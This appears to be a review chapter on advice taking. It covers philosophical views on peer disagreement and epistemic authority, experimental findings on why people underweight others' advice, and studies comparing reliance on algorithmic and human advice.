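These calculations require the judge to estimate how accurate she and the advisor are. Her own answer to the question in dispute can easily distort that estimate. If she feels sure that the person in the photograph weighs 150 pounds, an advisor who says 163 will seem less competent to her than he did before he answered. Philosophers disagree about whether she may judge him less competent because of that answer.

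In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, which holds that a judge generally may not give her own opinion more weight than an epistemic peer's. A peer is someone she considers as likely as herself to be right if they disagree. In Elga's example, two friends watch a horse race, and each has always thought the other just as good at judging races. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other becomes equally confident that Horse B did. Elga holds that each should now consider the two of them equally likely to be right.

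Elga, drawing on work by David Christensen, starts by supposing the opposite, that after each disagreement you are entitled to be 70 per cent confident that you were right. After a hundred disagreements, you could conclude that you had been right in about seventy of them and were therefore the better judge, without ever finding out who won a race. Elga considers this absurd, and he adds that it would be just as absurd if you had in fact been right more often, because comparing answers gave you no evidence of it.

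For numerical estimates, the view suggests a weight of 0.5, since two people with the same expected accuracy should count equally. A weight of 1 on a peer's advice would be as unjustified as a weight of 0, because it would treat the peer as a superior. But Elga doesn't recommend averaging in every case. He discusses an objection based on an example of Christensen's in which two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The average is $154, which is still far too high for a share of a modest bill.

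Elga replies that the judge should ask what she would have expected before doing the sum. She would have said that if she and her friend disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. But she would also have said that if her friend's answer struck her as insane, her friend was probably mistaken. In that case, she can keep her own answer without treating her confidence in it as evidence against her friend. If the friend finds her answer equally insane, and past disputes of this kind have gone either way, she should again give the two answers equal weight.

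The same principle covers advisors who are better or worse than the judge, as well as groups. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently assessed a question, the judge's own opinion should count for only a hundredth of the total. The same reasoning gives the advice a weight of 415/416 in the photograph experiment. Treating everyone, including oneself, as an equal can therefore mean giving almost all the weight to advice.

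Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of rain. One peer reads it correctly and says 20 per cent, and the other misreads it and says 80. Under equal weight, both should move to 50, although only one made a mistake. Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, under which what each should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on their disagreement. The peer who said 20 per cent may therefore have reason to move less than the one who said 80.

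Kelly says good reasoning can justify a person's belief even if the person has no independent way of checking that reasoning. Elga answers that both peers feel they have reasoned well, so neither can use the fact that one of them has. The dispute matters for measurement because, on Kelly's view, no single weight is right for everyone in the same position. If two judges receive each other's estimates as advice and both move halfway, one of them may have moved too far. An experimenter would have to assess the evidence itself to know which.

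The equal weight view also faces a problem when applied to itself, which Weatherson (2013) discusses in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Some philosophers reject the view, and someone who accepts it and regards those philosophers as peers seems obliged to become less confident in it.

### Complete deference

Elga also describes complete deference. A judge who treats a weather forecaster as an expert, in Elga's technical sense, adopts whatever probability the forecaster gives. This is reasonable only if the forecaster has all the judge's information and responds to it well. If the judge knows something the forecaster doesn't, she should believe what the forecaster would believe after learning it. Elga calls an advisor treated in this way a guru.

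In his example, the forecaster thinks rain is very unlikely, at 5 per cent, but doesn't know that the judge has been secretly seeding the clouds. Suppose the judge's figure is 90 per cent, and the forecaster would have said 85 if she had known about the seeding. A judge who treats the forecaster as a guru moves from 90 to 85. The judge's weight of advice is then 5/85, or 0.06, so an experimenter would conclude that the judge had almost ignored a forecaster whose judgment she trusts completely.

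Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a trusted forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, the judge should conclude that the forecaster has gone mad. Even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because the judge might be wrong to think him perfect.

Linda Zagzebski gives complete deference a larger role in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She adapts Joseph Raz's idea that a political authority's command is supposed to settle the matter for the person who receives it. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry. Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should likewise replace the judge's other reasons for believing something, rather than being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The judge still remembers her own reasons but no longer uses them to settle the question.

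According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski also holds that the reason to believe an authority doesn't depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed something else, the judge would have had reason to believe that instead. But Zagzebski requires a justification for treating someone as an authority. The judge must have concluded, after careful reflection, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. A judge who abdicates also adopts advice whatever it turns out to be, but without having drawn this conclusion.

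On this view, a judge should give an authority's advice a weight of 1. A judge who moves only four-fifths of the way toward it has made a mistake, because she is still counting her own estimate.

### Does replacing one's own judgment improve accuracy?

Raz's main argument for preemption is that it reduces the judge's mistakes. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does, and she forms her own view each time but leans somewhat toward the authority when they disagree. Raz argues that she will make mistakes at the authority's rate when she ends up following it and more often when she sticks with her own answer, so she can do as well as the authority only by following it every time.

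Suppose the judge answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the authority answers 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. The authority alone will be right on 27, and the judge alone on 7. If she always follows the authority, she gets 90 right. If she follows it in half of their disagreements, picked at random, she gets 80.

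Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash next. If green comes up 75 per cent of the time, rats always pick green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to pick green only 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right 62.5 per cent of the time if they can't predict the individual flashes.

The argument works less well for numerical estimates, because a judge can combine two numbers. Suppose her typical error is 20, the authority's is 10, and their errors are independent. If she replaces her estimate with the authority's, her typical error falls to 10, but if she gives the advice a weight of 0.8, it falls to 8.9. Raz does assume that the judge has no other relevant information, but her own estimate is relevant unless the advice already reflects it. It would in this example if the two errors had a correlation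 of 0.5, and the best weight would then be 1.

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) rejects preemption even for yes-or-no questions. She argues that a judge who makes exceptions, for example when the judge knows that the authority is wrong, could do better than one who always follows the authority. In the example above, suppose the judge overrides the authority in 10 of their 34 disagreements and is right in 6 of them. She then gets 92 answers right instead of 90. But if she is right in only 3 of the 10, her total falls to 86. Making exceptions improves her record only if she is right in more than half of them, which is hard to achieve because she is right in only about a fifth of all their disagreements.

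Lackey also argues that an authority's good record would not justify preemption even if following the authority every time were best. The judge could keep her own reasons, find each time that the authority's opinion outweighed them, and give the same answers as if she had set them aside. We therefore can't tell from an observed weight of 1 whether a judge set her own evidence aside or considered it and found it too weak to matter.

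### The problem of outrageous advice

Lackey's other objections concern authorities who say things that are plainly false. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, the churchgoer should believe him, despite everything she knows about men and women.

Zagzebski replies that if a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient has good reason to stop regarding the doctor as an authority. The patient trusts her belief that nobody should take so many pills more than she trusts her judgment that the doctor is a good guide. Preemption applies only while she regards the doctor as an authority.

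Lackey finds this inadequate for two reasons. Members of some communities, such as cults, never doubt their authorities for making outrageous claims, because those same authorities taught them what to find outrageous. Their beliefs would be rational by Zagzebski's standard. Lackey also asks how the advice could seem outrageous to someone who has set aside her other evidence. The patient can recognise that 4,000 pills is absurd only by comparing the advice with what she already knows, and Lackey says this comparison is a way of weighing evidence.

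The second point is hard to answer if preemption covers every use of the judge's own knowledge. A defender could say that preemption covers only the question the authority has answered, so the judge may still use what she knows to check whether the authority is reliable. That would protect the patient, but it would also bring preemption much closer to Lackey's own position, on which a judge follows an expert unless she has strong evidence against the advice.

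Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisors, whose opinions are evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Her model is a trial, where expert witnesses testify for both sides and the jurors have to reach the verdict. Such experts should be able to explain their opinions and answer questions, so people can assess them on more than their record. People who weigh an expert's opinion this way also still have other evidence if they later lose faith in the expert, whereas someone who relied entirely on an authority might have ignored that evidence or never looked for it.

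The best defence of preemption may be that people can't always trust themselves to weigh evidence. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is very good at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own, the prejudices that make her unreliable may also affect the weighing. The judge who overrates herself fivefold has a similar problem. When she weights the estimates as she sees fit, her typical error is 12 pounds, while a rule of always adopting the advice would reduce it to 10. But she needs good grounds for choosing that rule, and someone who misjudges her own ability that badly may also be bad at recognising who deserves her trust.

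A judge who treats advice as evidence can still give it a weight of 1. She may have so little evidence of her own that the advice completely outweighs it, or the advisor may have already taken her evidence into account, so counting it again would be a mistake. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that people should not always add an authority's reasons to their own, nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

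On both Lackey's and Zagzebski's views, a sensible judge in the photograph experiment might adopt a plausible figure from an advisor with an excellent record but should reject an absurd one. Lackey would say that what the judge sees outweighs the advice, and Zagzebski that the judge no longer regards the advisor as an authority.

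## Why do people give other people's advice too little weight?

In most judge-advisor experiments, judges move less than halfway toward the advice, even when the advisor is as accurate as they are. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving advice less weight, relative to one's own opinion, than the accuracy of the two justifies. Laboratory experiments have shown it many times, but nobody has found a single cause that explains all of it.

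### How the finding emerged

In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer studied why people take advice at all. They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. According to Yaniv, participants moved about 20 to 30 per cent of the way toward the advisor's estimates.

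Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help outright. All judges took more advice from people with more experience than they had, and the amount depended on the difference in experience, which suggests they were trying to be accurate. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer thought the judges did this to share responsibility for a possible mistake. If some of the weight comes from politeness or a wish to share blame, judges may believe the advice even less than their weights suggest.

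*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) bases its account of advice on egocentric discounting and on how advisors acquire reputations. Its first study, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes as typical of the field, had much the same design as Yaniv's 2004 experiment with historical dates. Judges could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both. They also formed opinions of their advisors quickly and revised them unevenly, so an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

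In Yaniv's experiment, the average weight was 0.27. The right average for the group was 0.5, so the less knowledgeable students should have averaged above 0.5, but 28 of the 30 students averaged below it.

### How large is the effect?

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 53 articles, covering 17,296 people. The average weight of advice was 0.39, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.42. This is higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that earlier reviews reported, but still below 0.5.

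The weight depended mainly on what the experimenter told judges about the advisor.

| What the description suggested about the advice | Average weight | Average adjusted for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The adjustment estimates the average on the assumption that some studies that found low weights were never published. Bailey and colleagues found signs of such missing studies in the results as a whole, but no clear signs in any one of these groups. The true averages may therefore be a little lower than the published ones.

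A weight of 0.48 is close to 0.5, the benchmark for an advisor who is no better than the judge. But some of the "high quality" advice came from supposed experts, and some was the average of many people's estimates, which can justify a weight close to 1. Judges may therefore have heavily discounted the best advice too.

People gave advice that sounded poor almost as much weight as advice they knew nothing about. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people fear bad advice from an average advisor more than they value the chance of good advice, so they treat an unknown advisor much like a poor one. Bailey and colleagues describe the two weights as no different, although one of their analyses found a small difference.

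The judges' average age, the proportion of women and the individualism of their country had no detectable effect on the weight they gave advice. Whether judges could choose to receive advice, and whether it came from one advisor or several, also made no detectable difference. Paying judges for accuracy was related to the weight when Bailey and colleagues analysed payment alone, but not when they also accounted for the advisor's description and the type of question.

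Some of these results rest on little evidence. Fewer than 5 per cent of the studies looked at optional advice, and only one included adults over 65. Bailey and colleagues didn't test their conclusion that the actual accuracy of the advice had no influence of its own, because they could code accuracy for only 35 per cent of the results and left it out of the combined analysis.

Nearly all the variation in weights came from real differences between studies and between conditions within the same study, and less than 1 per cent came from chance differences between samples. So 0.39 is a poor prediction for any particular setting.

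### Access to one's own reasons

Yaniv argues that judges give advice too little weight because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. A student who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 may remember something about the period, but doesn't know what the advisor's answer of 1830 is based on. If people weight opinions by the evidence they can recall, they will favour their own.

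This fits Yaniv's finding that more knowledgeable students discounted advice more. But those students should have relied more on themselves anyway, because their estimates were probably better. Soll and Mannes (2011) ran a stronger test, taking away the judges' reasons by removing the cues on which they had based their first estimates. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) report in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that the judges discounted advice as much as before.

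Trouche and colleagues secretly swapped the judge's answer with the advice. In their first experiment, 99 people recruited online estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each answer again beside one that supposedly came from another participant, and could revise their answer. On one question, the answer labelled as their own was false, and the "advice" was their real answer. Someone who had answered 65, for example, would read that they had answered 76 and that another participant had answered 65.

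When the experimenters explained the trick afterward, 23 per cent of participants said they had noticed it. The analysis covers the other 76 people. If they had relied on their original reasons, they should have favoured the advice, because it was their own original answer. Instead, in this experiment and three similar ones, people favoured the number they believed was theirs.

People might still make up reasons for whatever they take to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues tested this by putting participants in one experiment under time pressure, and the participants discounted advice just as much. This makes invented reasons a less likely explanation, though people may need only a moment to invent one.

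Reasons could still matter despite these results. People guessing a country's life expectancy may have few reasons for their guesses, and Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which judges discounted advice less after exchanging arguments with their advisors. Not knowing the advisor's reasons may therefore matter more than remembering one's own.

The label matters, but a number may also gain weight simply because it is familiar. Harvey and Harries (2004) had judges combine forecasts from four advisors, one of which was sometimes the judge's own earlier forecast presented as an advisor's. Judges gave it as much weight as they gave a forecast openly labelled as theirs. They gave less weight only to a forecast that both came from someone else and carried someone else's label. Trouche and colleagues also found signs that people give more weight to answers they have seen before.

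### Belief in one's own superiority

Many people overrate their abilities, and a judge who thinks she is better than her advisor will give his estimate less weight. Soll and Mannes asked judges to rate their own ability and the advisor's. The judges tended to overrate themselves, but this seems to explain only some of the discounting, because they still discounted advice after Soll and Mannes had allowed for it.

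The swapped answers don't show how much it explains, because someone who thinks she is better than other people will favour any number she believes is hers, even if it isn't.

### Anchoring on the first answer

The judge's first answer may also act as an anchor, a starting number that pulls later estimates toward it. Trouche and colleagues doubt this because anchors usually lose their effect quickly, while judges still discount advice even after several other tasks in between. But experimenters often show judges their first answer again alongside the advice, as Yaniv did, and this could renew the anchor's effect.

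If anchoring on a stated answer were the only reason people discount advice, judges who never gave a first answer would not discount it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this as part of a series of experiments on people who couldn't see what they were estimating.

In the first experiment, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods and earned a bonus for each answer within 15 per cent of the truth. About half saw the name of the food, gave an estimate, and then saw five other people's estimates before answering again. For example, a student who guessed 100 calories for an orange might then see 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50. The "blindfolded" students saw a letter instead of the name, along with six estimates from people who knew what the food was.

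The students who could see the question were off by an average of 91.2 calories at first and 76.2 after the advice. The blindfolded students were off by only 66.0, although they didn't know what food they were judging.

Students who knew the food kept their first estimate in 52.5 per cent of cases. The blindfolded students had no opinion to protect, and they stayed closer to the average of the six estimates. Taking that average would have reduced the error to about 55, so the students who knew the food achieved only about two-fifths of the possible improvement. They had six opinions, including their own, but did about as well as if they had averaged two.

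In the second experiment, with 89 students, nobody gave a first estimate. Both groups saw six other people's estimates and differed only in whether they knew the name of the food. The errors were almost the same as before, at 76.0 for those who knew it and 66.1 for those who didn't. The effect therefore occurs even when people don't state an answer first. But a student who reads "orange" probably thinks of a number anyway and may then prefer the estimates closest to it, so anchoring on an unstated answer is still possible.

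Blindfolded students were also more accurate in a third experiment, in which they made an estimate, then learned the food's name and could revise the estimate. In all three experiments, they were less confident than the students who could see the question. In the first, they put their chance of being within 15 per cent of the truth at 47 per cent, while the others put theirs at 56 per cent.

Hiding the question helped because these students knew no more about calories than the people advising them. A dietitian who couldn't see the food would be unable to use her expertise. Even an ordinary judge would lose a way to spot bad advice, since 320 calories is implausible for an orange but not for a food identified only by a letter.

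### Task difficulty

People discount advice less when the question is hard. In two studies, Gino and Moore (2007) found average weights of 0.41 and 0.39 for easy tasks, and 0.52 and 0.54 for difficult ones. Bailey and colleagues found a similar pattern when judges had no information about the advisor's quality, with an average weight of 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts.

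Van Swol (2011) found that people took more advice on a challenging factual question than on a matter of personal taste. People have a reason to consult others about a fact they don't know, but they may not care whether a stranger likes the same films they do.

An easy question doesn't in itself give judges a reason to discount advice, because it is usually easy for the advisor too. If the judge and the advisor become more accurate by the same amount, the best weight is still 0.5. Judges may notice when their own answer is reliable but forget that the advisor's may be too. If so, difficulty affects discounting by changing how much more accurate than the advisor judges think they are.

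### The case for being wary

The explanations so far treat discounting as an error, but Jaquiery argues in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* that this view of the judge's problem is too narrow. Outside the laboratory, advisors can be careless or dishonest, and people who trust them too much can come to serious harm. Genetic and cultural evolution may therefore have favoured a general expectation that one's own information is more reliable than other people's, and a few minutes with a helpful stranger in an experiment would do little to change it.

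Trouche and colleagues similarly argue that other people's interests rarely match our own exactly, so it makes sense to favour what we already believe unless we hear a good argument or have evidence that the advisor is honest and competent. They call this vigilant conservatism. It describes what discounting might be for, so it could be true whichever mental process produces the discounting.

If people discount advice because they are wary, they should discount it less when they trust the advisor's motives. Jaquiery tested this with a task in which participants dated events by placing an 11-year marker on a timeline. Each participant had two advisors, one who would supposedly always give the best advice possible and one who might sometimes mislead them. In fact, a computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way.

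Participants rated each piece of advice for honesty before making a final decision. The average weight was 0.60 for advice they considered honest, 0.32 for advice they thought might be deceptive and 0.18 for advice they thought was deceptive. Even when they considered the advice honest, they gave it more weight if it came from the "always honest" advisor (0.67) than if it came from the other advisor (0.48). The experiment was small, with 11 people in the comparison of honesty ratings and 15 in the comparison of advisors, but an earlier study with the same design had produced the same results.

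Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, studied advice from real people whose interests could conflict with the judge's. Two players answered the same questions in turn. When the players had an incentive to compete, the advice was less honest and had less influence. Wariness was sensible under competition because some advisors tried to mislead.

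But in Yaniv's experiments, the advice came from other students who had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Jaquiery accepts that people in such experiments would give better answers and earn more if they relied more on advice. A habit of caution may serve them well over a lifetime and still cost them money on these questions. Caution is also hard to justify when experimenters tell people exactly where the advice comes from, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did.

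People may give advice too little weight even when they trust the advisor, as participants in Jaquiery's experiment probably did with the advisor they trusted most. The advice was off by about 8 years on average, while participants' first answers were off by about 19. Since the computer generated the advice independently of those answers, the best weight for the advice was roughly 0.85.

The evolutionary part of the argument is harder to test. It predicts that people will be cautious about advice by default, but not whether they will give it an average weight of 0.2 or 0.4. The experiments show that people respond to an advisor's motives, but people could have learned to do this from experience rather than evolved to do it.

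### A test with high stakes

Most of this evidence comes from people who had little to lose. Løhre and Halkjelsvik instead studied five seasons of *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a Norwegian television game show whose format is much like a judge-advisor experiment. Contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow would walk in 24 hours. Three times per show, they could ask for advice and then change their answer. They could use each of three sources once: friends or family, celebrities in the studio, and the average answer of viewers from their hometown.

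A contestant could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. By the final round, the average amount at stake was about a month's salary. The 49 contestants received 144 pieces of advice and gave them an average weight of 0.58, well above the usual laboratory figure. They adopted the advice completely 22 per cent of the time. They ignored it completely only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 60 per cent in several laboratory studies.

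The high stakes may have made contestants more willing to listen. They usually waited until the last rounds to use advice, when more money was at stake, even though those questions were no harder. But contestants playing for larger sums in the final round didn't give advice more weight than those playing for smaller ones.

The show also differed from a laboratory experiment in other ways that might have increased the weight. The questions were unusual and hard to answer, advisors often explained their estimates, and contestants may not have wanted to reject a friend's help on national television. Contestants also chose when to ask, but the weight was no higher in the early rounds, when they could ask or wait, than in the last ones, when most had to use their remaining advice or lose it. The study can't separate the effects of the other differences.

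Contestants' self-confidence may also have mattered. The same person tended to give advice less weight after winning more rounds without help, although contestants who won more often than others did not take less advice overall. Løhre and Halkjelsvik treat the first result with caution because it depends on small changes in each contestant's record.

Relying more on advice did little to improve accuracy. Contestants' final answers were off by 22 per cent of the response scale on average, the same as if they had always ignored the advice or always adopted it. Averaging their own estimates with the advice would have reduced the error only to 21 per cent, because contestants and advisors erred in opposite directions only about a fifth of the time, so their errors rarely cancelled out.

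By one standard, the contestants still discounted advice. The hometown average probably combined hundreds or thousands of answers, so a contestant who counted herself as one person among them would have given it a weight close to 1, but the actual weight was 0.61. This did contestants little harm, because the hometown averages were no more accurate than their own answers. Winning also depended on beating the average of all the viewers playing along, so the most accurate strategy wasn't necessarily the best one for winning.

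### What judges learn over repeated trials

Advice on one question can also improve a judge's answers to later questions. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) tests whether judges' first estimates become more accurate as they receive advice. A judge whose estimates of distances are usually much higher than her advisor's may realise that she tends to overestimate and make a lower first estimate on the next question.

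In the first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. They answered 10 questions without advice. For the next 20, one group received advice from the same person each time, another from a different person each time, and a third received none. Before any advice, the three groups' first estimates were off by about 60 to 66 per cent on average. The error then fell to 49 per cent with one advisor and 46 per cent with changing advisors, but was 70 per cent without advice.

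In the second experiment, 132 students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer. Some received advice from the best, middle or worst performer among 61 earlier participants, and knew the advisor's rank. Advice from the best or middle performer made first estimates more accurate than no advice did. First estimates were somewhat less accurate with the worst performer's advice than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

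In the third experiment, students again estimated distances, this time with advice from the best or worst of 76 people. First estimates improved for 84 per cent of the students with the best advisor and 55 per cent of those with the worst. Telling students the advisor's rank made no significant difference to how much they learned. They never saw the correct answers, so they must have judged the advice partly by how plausible it looked.

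Schultze and colleagues then compared the total improvement in final estimates with the part that came from revising an answer after seeing advice on that question. The table gives both as percentage-point reductions in average error.

| Task and advisor | Total improvement | Part from revising the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, randomly chosen advisors | 28 | 5 |
| Weights, best advisor | 139 | 22 |
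| Weights, middle advisor | 86 | 5 |
| Distances, best advisor | 32 | 8 |

In each case, about three-quarters or more of the improvement was already present in the first estimates. The exact shares are uncertain because Schultze and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and a few students with extremely inaccurate estimates could greatly affect the averages. The last experiment also had no group without advice, so its total comes from comparing students' answers before and after they started receiving advice. Learning would probably matter less among people who already know roughly how large the answers should be.

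These results mean that a judge in a long experiment can have a low weight of advice even when advice has influenced her a lot. Suppose she would have guessed 3,000 kilometres at the start, but her advisor's earlier advice has taught her to guess 2,000. If the advisor now says 1,800 and she stays at 2,000, her weight of advice is 0. The formula doesn't count the 1,000 kilometres she had already moved because of the advisor.

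## Do people give more weight to advice from algorithms or from people?

Experiments have found both. Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than on a person, or less than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm. The best-known paper on aversion measured something different from the best-known paper on appreciation, so both sets of results can be true even though they seem to contradict each other.

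### What happens when people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer. They read application data from past business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A model built on the same kind of data made predictions too.

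One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. A second made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

Among people who saw both records, the model's forecasts were more accurate, off by about 23 percentiles on average, while their own were off by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. The same thing happened when the human forecaster was another participant, and when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

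Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who were shown both records saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

Seeing the model's record lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the first study, people who had seen neither record rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. People who had seen both gave ratings of 2.63 and 2.66.

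Part of the reason may be that people expected far too much. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but participants got about 2. A shortfall that large is a good reason to lose confidence in the model, but people who had seen both records had the evidence to see that they should lose confidence in themselves too.

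Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were put off an algorithm by seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes were smaller than the alternative's. People who had not seen the model err were more confident in it than in the human forecaster, and they either preferred it or were indifferent. Yet researchers often cite the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues give examples, including one article that cites it to show that people trust humans more than computers. More recently, *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of predictions for the 2024 Olympics, cites it for the claim that most people are sceptical of advice from AI. The confusion is understandable, because the paper opens with earlier studies in which people did prefer human forecasts.

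Some people still chose the model after seeing it perform. In the larger airline study, among people who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

### When the algorithm's label adds weight

Logg and colleagues tested whether judges give the same advice a different weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from people. The judges did not see how accurate the algorithm or the people had been.

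| Task | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how attractive one stranger would find another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with a single person as the human advisor | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment for a chance at $100. On average, the researchers expected the algorithm label to reduce the weight participants gave the advice by 0.14, but the label increased it by 0.12.

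The effect of the label, though, includes whatever judges infer from it about the quality of the advice. In the song experiment, judges read either that an algorithm had estimated the rank or that the estimate combined the guesses of 275 people. Both groups actually saw the average of those guesses. A judge who assumed that the algorithm had analysed sales data would have had a sensible reason to give its estimate more weight.

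In a further experiment, 403 people did the airline task from the aversion studies without seeing anyone's record. When they could base their bonus on either an algorithm's estimate or another participant's, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, a smaller majority, 66 per cent, still chose the algorithm's.

Expertise made a larger difference. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. Both groups did the photograph task and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online group again gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its label.

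This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the online group did better than the professionals when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The result is based on only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12 per cent chance to something that happened. The result is decent evidence that these professionals dismissed useful advice, but it gives only a rough indication of how much accuracy experts in general lose by doing so.

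### Why the results differ

A person who picks her own forecast over a model's may distrust the model or overrate herself. The 88 and 66 per cent figures suggest the second explanation. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm whether the alternative was themselves or someone else (3.72 and 3.80 out of 5), but they were more confident in their own estimate (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53). Some apparent algorithm aversion is therefore ordinary egocentric discounting, which would also affect a human advisor. Egocentric discounting can't explain all of it, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model make errors put people off it even when the alternative was a stranger.

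The answer also depends on which person the algorithm is compared with. Promberger and Baron (2006) found that people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation of surgery than a computer's. But a doctor has training that a random participant in an online study lacks. People may favor whichever source seems more competent, which would explain why they prefer a doctor to an unfamiliar program but an algorithm to a stranger's guess.

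People do not always become averse to an algorithm's advice after seeing the algorithm make errors. Darrah and colleagues tried to produce this aversion in two preregistered judge-advisor studies by giving judges feedback that showed the algorithm was good but not perfect. Judges received identical advice under different labels, and they discounted it less when they believed that an algorithm had at least partly produced it.

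The difference may lie in what participants could do with the advice. Suppose a judge thinks her own typical error is 10 and the algorithm's is 9, and that their errors are independent. She should choose the algorithm's estimate if she has to pick one, and give it a weight of 0.55 if she can combine it with her own. She then sees the algorithm make some mistakes and raises her estimate of its error to 11. She now drops the algorithm if she has to choose, but only lowers its weight to 0.45 if she can combine the estimates. A small loss of confidence can therefore reverse a choice while changing a weight only slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, fits this explanation. It found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

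*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments with about 1,500 people, who estimated how many people were in a photograph. The advice they received supposedly came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight participants gave the advice on easy photographs, and a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (0.14) than for the crowd (0.11), as the aversion studies would suggest. Overall, they still relied more on the algorithm than on the crowd.

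The preference can reverse in matters of taste. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred book, film and joke recommendations from friends, who knew their tastes, to those of a recommender system. Their own attraction experiment did not show this reversal, but its participants were predicting a stranger's taste, and the human advice came from 48 anonymous raters who knew no more about the stranger than they did.

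Even with the same task and advisors, the answer can depend on what the experimenter records. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both equally often. The study's statistical model of response times suggests that participants wanted more evidence before either accepting or rejecting the algorithm's advice, an aversion that agreement rates alone would not have shown.

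People's opinions of a source also poorly predict how much it influences them. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle distinguish people's reaction to the content of advice from their view of its source. They found in two survey studies that an AI advisor persuaded people as strongly as a human one. In a 2024 preprint cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Logg and Schlund attribute the whole conflict between aversion and appreciation to the difference between hypothetical and real judgments.

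### What the pooled studies show

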